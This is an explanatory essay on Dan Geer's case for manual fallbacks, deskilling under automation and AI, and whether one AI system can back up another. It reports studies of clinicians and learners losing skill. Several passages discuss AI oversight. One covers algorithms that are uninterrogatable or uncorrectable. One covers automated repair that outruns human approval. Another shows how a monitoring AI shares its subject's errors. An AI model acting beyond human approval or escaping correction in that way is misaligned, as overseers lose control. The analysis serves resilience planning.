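Existing analog plant may already be paid for, as Geer argues, but maintaining it and practicing with it still take paid staff time. He called the cost of rebuilding lost plant "unleviable", meaning more than any government could raise in taxes. That is plausible for a whole society's buildings, switches and skills, but it doesn't mean that every manual valve is too expensive to replace.

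A simple test is whether the yearly upkeep costs less than the losses the fallback would prevent in an average year:

yearly upkeep < yearly chance of failure × loss prevented per failure

If an airline expected a $500 million failure once every 20 years, a fallback that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to $25 million a year. One that prevented a tenth of the loss would be worth up to $2.5 million a year. This calculation leaves out the value of keeping an option that would be hard to rebuild, and including it would strengthen Geer's case. The calculation also requires a probability of failure, and Geer argues that hidden dependence makes such probabilities unreliable.

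The San Diego study shows why operators may spend too little even if they do this calculation correctly. A hospital that cuts drills keeps the savings, but its neighbors bear part of the losses when it fails. Geer wrote that a balance sheet will never justify "retaining human skills." Losses that fall on others are a reason for a public requirement or a subsidy, though they don't show that every fallback is worth keeping.

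Skills are also harder to preserve than equipment. Ukraine's crews could start switching by hand immediately because they were still familiar with it. A utility that has automated its substations could keep the manual controls but lack people who know the safe order for using them. Regular drills can partly address this, but they take staff time and may themselves interrupt service.

A harder problem for Geer is that manual systems can also fail from shared causes. He wrote that older manual mechanisms "in almost all cases" have no common-mode failures between them. That is reasonable for software flaws, since no virus can infect a paper form or a hand valve. But both need people, and crews who drive to substations need fuel and a way to talk to the control room. The CI Fortify guidance warns that in a crisis, operators will compete for fuel, chemicals, vendors and incident responders. Ten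 utilities could each pass a stress test on their own while relying on the same fuel supplier, so a useful test would have to cover several operators at once.

A fallback need not carry the normal load, which partly answers the objection about volume. An electric utility can supply a hospital before a shopping mall, and an airline can fly fewer routes. The guidance's delivery targets for critical customers follow this logic. But Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that while energy and transport companies can choose one customer over another when capacity falls, the water sector isn't designed to work that way.

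## How does automation erode the ability to recover, and what does AI change?

A manual fallback works only while somebody can still do the job by hand. Geer's fullest account of how people lose that ability is about aviation, which he chose as his example in *A Rubicon* because researchers have studied its safety so thoroughly. In 1997 Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, gave a talk called "Children of the Magenta", after the magenta line that marks the planned route on a cockpit screen. Rudis (2025) writes in *Children Of The MagentAI* that Vanderburgh had noticed pilots who followed the line well but struggled to take over when the automation failed. This is deskilling, the loss of human ability that occurs when a machine takes over a task and people stop practicing it.

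In June 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected in turbulence over the Atlantic. The pilots had little recent practice flying by hand at high altitude. They made the wrong control inputs, the aircraft stalled, and they did not recognize the stall, although they could have recovered from it.

Geer took his conclusion from the journalist William Langewiesche, who described "a spiral in which poor human performance begets automation", which makes people worse at the task and so leads to more automation. Each step can look sensible, as when an airline buys a better autopilot because its pilots make mistakes. The pilots then fly by hand less often and make more mistakes when they have to. Those occasions also tend to be the hardest, because something has already gone wrong. Geer expected the same of drivers if a government reserved a stretch of highway for self-driving cars.

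Langewiesche also thought that modern jets had let people become pilots without ever learning the basic skills. Practice can restore a lost skill, but a person who never learned it needs training from the beginning.

Rudis points out that flying became much safer as airlines automated it, and that the industry responded to the accidents with better training in manual flight. The aviation record therefore does not show that automation was a mistake. In his essay, Geer likewise quoted a 2013 editorial in *Aviation Week* that called for crews to fly a minimum number of takeoffs and landings by hand every six months, which is what his phrase "continuously exercised" would mean in a cockpit.

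### From pilots to algorithms

Geer had been thinking about deskilling in his own field for years. In a column on the division of labor, Geer (2009) argued that once work becomes specialized enough to be routine, automation soon follows, and that the makers of mass-market software never expect its users to become competent. According to Rudis, Geer himself extended the pilot comparison to security analysts who rely on automated tools to detect attacks, in a 2015 column.

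The problem became more urgent for Geer in August 2016, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament for programs competing without human help. He ranked it as the third turning point in the history of his field, after Microsoft's decision to build Internet connections into Windows 95 and the arrival of professional attackers around 2006. He predicted that fully automatic programs would soon match defenses that had required human experts. He was right about the direction. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that seven teams in DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge found 54 vulnerabilities in a target system in four hours of computing.

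Geer's main worry about such programs was that nobody would be able to examine their reasoning. In a column for USENIX (2017), he argued that people give more data to the automation they value most. Handling more data requires more efficient algorithms, and the more efficient an algorithm is, the harder it is to know what it is really doing. He also argued that past some threshold, dependence on automation can't be reversed.

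His remedy was interrogatability, which means that people can usefully ask an algorithm why it made a decision. In 2018 he insisted that designers ensure this before society comes to depend on an algorithm, because replacing it afterwards would be costly, if it were possible at all. He added that being any one of "uninterrogatable, uncorrectable, unlocatable" is enough to make an algorithm autonomous. For example, a program that controls a water company's pumps would count as autonomous if the company's engineers could not find out why it acts, could not change what it does, or could not tell where it is running.

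That definition is broad, but it makes sense when a system has no fallback. Most people would say that engineers still control a pump program they can't explain if they can switch it off, but switching it off is a real choice only if the company has another way to pump water. Without one, the engineers have to leave the program running however little they trust it. This is a good engineering reason to connect interrogatability with analog fallback, although it is an inference from Geer's argument and not the connection he made.

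Geer's own argument was political. A free society has to tolerate what its members do with their freedom, and he found it hard to imagine an algorithm tolerating what its rules forbid. He concluded that people must prevent algorithms from gaining a monopoly on the use of force. To do so, society has to keep its ability to live with "that which is not managed by the algorithms", which requires a non-digital space for those who prefer it. The argument gives a reason for the space to exist, but little guidance on how large it must be or which services it should include.

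### Fast repair and runaway trains

Geer's preference for instant recovery conflicts with this. In 2018 he warned that driving repair time to zero "may be circular", because instant repair leaves no time for a person to approve it. The result would be "runaway trains". In his later interview with The Cipher Brief, he recommended instant recovery without addressing his earlier warning.

As in the aviation case, staff who no longer repair routine faults lose the practice they need for unusual ones. Automated repair could therefore also lengthen the worst outages, even if it shortened most of them.

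Geer's 2017 column partly resolves the conflict with a rule that automation will increase risk where a capable person is available and can reduce it where nobody is. A program that restarts a crashed server at a site with no staff reduces risk, but one that replaces a good control-room operator increases it. Geer also thought that a human in the loop matters more for more important decisions. Under his rule, though, if a company automates a job and its operators lose their skills, capable people are no longer available, and automation that would have increased risk ten years earlier can now reduce it.

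Geer's proposal for updates is narrower and easier to defend. He told The Cipher Brief that anyone who uses automatic updates needs automatic rollback "at the very least". Rollback returns a machine to an earlier state known to work, so nobody has to trust a repair that an algorithm has just generated. It would have helped in the CrowdStrike failure only if it worked offline and ran before the faulty file could crash the computer again.

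Generative AI makes both testing and rollback harder. Ordinary software is supposed to give the same output for the same input, while a generative model has randomness built in and is less useful without it. Restoring an earlier version of the model would therefore not guarantee the same answers as before. Geer suggested that his old question of whether to accept automatic updates may no longer matter, because such a system's behavior varies all the time and its users can't see the changes.

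Geer had previously wanted organizations to hold back new software until they had experience with it, as drug companies do with clinical trials. For AI, he thought only live use could be a realistic test, since no sample can represent what happens when the whole world starts using a product like ChatGPT. He admitted that this might "erase what I've said in other situations". A staged release would still limit the damage, because a trial on 1% of users puts fewer people at risk even if it misses problems that appear only at full scale.

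### Can one AI back up another?

Geer also asked in the interview whether an AI system needs a second one to watch it, and how much energy that would take (half as much again, twice as much or ten times as much), but he did not answer. Whether the two systems make the same mistakes matters more than the energy.

Suppose two AI systems each miss 5% of the faults in a power network. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of faults get past both. If the second system misses half of the faults that the first one misses, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. This is the same common-mode problem as with the identical pump controllers, but it is harder to see because the two systems may come from different companies.

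The 2017 USENIX column quotes early evidence that neural networks share weaknesses. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny change to an image, designed to make one network misclassify it, could also cause errors in a network trained on different data. Researchers in France and Switzerland later found single patterns that caused errors when added to most natural images, and these worked across several networks. Both results concern image recognition and inputs designed to cause errors, so they bear more on attacks than on ordinary faults.

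*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared the ordinary errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-choice question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A second AI can therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, but operators should not multiply the two error rates as if they were independent. That warning applies Geer's reasoning about diversity. He used the image studies to ask whether a human in the loop is "a liability or a failsafe", not whether one AI can back up another.

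A human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed experiments in which clinicians read medical images with AI help. Their accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. Reviewers are probably a better check if they record their own judgment before seeing the machine's.

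### "Losing the plot", 2025

Geer returned to autonomy in June 2025 with Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who had joined OpenAI in 2024. Aitel and Geer (2025) warned in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that "autonomy means losing the plot". When AI systems rewrite their own code and decide which threats matter, people lose track of why the code exists. They then have to ask why an AI considered something a bug, as well as why it fixed it.

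In 2018 Geer wrote that nobody should trust an algorithm they cannot verify. His 2025 essay with Aitel starts from similar fears but is much more welcoming to AI. Aitel and Geer wanted institutions to "embrace and guide" AI decision-making, regulators to replace periodic audits with continuous monitoring by AI, and developers to record which models, prompts and data produced their code. They repeated Geer's definition of security and his concern about silent failure, but they did not ask anyone to keep a manual fallback. This omission doesn't show that Geer has changed his mind about power or water, because the essay is about writing and checking software, where a paper alternative makes little sense. It does leave open what people should do if the monitoring AI fails.

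The essay's account of what AI could not do was soon out of date. Aitel and Geer saw many obstacles to language models surpassing even an average person at reading code for bugs. They also thought that judging whether attackers could exploit a flaw was "firmly beyond current AI capabilities". That same month, XBOW, an AI company, reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws for rewards, after submitting more than 1,000 flaws in a few months.

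By April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as "better than all but the most skilled humans" at finding flaws, according to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*. The model could also chain flaws together to get past defenses, which requires working out which ones are exploitable. Attackers had already begun to use such abilities. Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude in a campaign against about thirty targets, which the company disclosed in November 2025, and that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

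The essay also reported that AI was writing 25% of new code at Google at the end of 2024. According to Rudis, the startup investor Y Combinator reported that AI had generated 95% of the code at a quarter of the startups in its winter 2025 group. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting code, but by the second figure, people at those startups seldom write the software they are responsible for.

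These changes make the warning about losing the plot more urgent. Aitel and Geer expected people to keep the harder job of deciding which flaws matter. If AI does that too, people will get less practice at it, and fewer will be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies performed without AI at several clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall.

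Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that overreliance on the AI might be part of the explanation. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the researchers did not assign examinations at random, so something else could have changed between the two periods.

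A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
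|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse than before. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a growth. The Lancet study's estimate was a 31% fall, with a range of 11% to 47%. The ranges overlap, so the studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

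The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in their other examinations, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they no longer had it, and suggested that any loss may fade with time. For someone planning a fallback, the Lancet study is closer to the first day of an outage, when staff who used AI the day before must work without it, and the Norwegian trial is closer to the weeks and months that follow. If both are right, regular sessions without AI might prevent much of the loss, as hand-flown landings are meant to do for pilots, though neither study tested this.

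Experiments on learning bear on Langewiesche's other group, the people who never acquire the skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 191 people to solve a series of fraction problems with an AI assistant and 163 others to work alone. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The people who had used AI did worse and were less persistent. The exercise was brief, so it shows that the effect can appear quickly but not how long it lasts.

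How people use AI also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards than students without it. A version designed to guide students largely removed the harm. In another experiment, by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. However, a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues detected no loss of skill after the help ended. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study assessed only six doctors.

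In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Predictions based on how well people did with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. This may be the most useful result for Geer's stress tests, because a utility that judges its operators by their normal, assisted performance could make the same mistake. It can avoid this only by testing them with the AI switched off.

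Even if workers keep all their skills, there may be too few of them to take over when automation fails. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found per 1,000 women from 5.0 to 6.4 and cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. But if a hospital reduced its readers in proportion and then lost the AI, the remaining readers would face almost 80% more work.

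### Where there is no human fallback

Former CISA director Jen Easterly holds nearly the opposite of Geer's 2018 view. OODA Loop's *Former CISA Director Jen Easterly on Securing Software at Scale* summarizes her argument that insecure code is the underlying problem and that AI offers "the only realistic path to systemic resilience". CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly calls for AI defenses that constantly look for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker arrives. If attackers work at machine speed, a defense that waits for a person to approve each step may be too slow.

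AI could also shorten repairs by diagnosing faults and rebuilding damaged systems faster than technicians can. But an AI service in a distant data center can't help a utility that has lost its network connection. An operator who relies on AI for recovery would need a local copy with its own power supply, and would have to test it under those conditions. Ji and Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, recommend testing how systems perform under attack and shortening recovery times, which fits Geer's approach whether people or machines do the repairs.

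Some jobs are too large to do by hand, no matter how many trained people are available. Delta's staff could not assign crews manually during the CrowdStrike outage. Geer accepted a similar limit in his 2017 column, where he cited a forecast of 45 trillion networked sensors by 2035 and wrote that systems of that scale "cannot be supervised". He didn't say what their fallback should be. It could be a simpler program that operators fully understand, or it could be to do less, which is what he means by "diminished" operation.

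Disconnecting from the Internet is a third. In January 2003, an investment bank did so for a week while its staff repaired the flaw that the SQL Slammer worm was exploiting. Healey, who was on the security team that advised the bank to disconnect, expects AI to bring back such incidents in the near term (*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, 2026). The National Academies also see a parallel with the early 2000s but point out that societies now depend far more on digital systems. A bank that wanted to disconnect for a week today would first have to find out which of its services could keep running.
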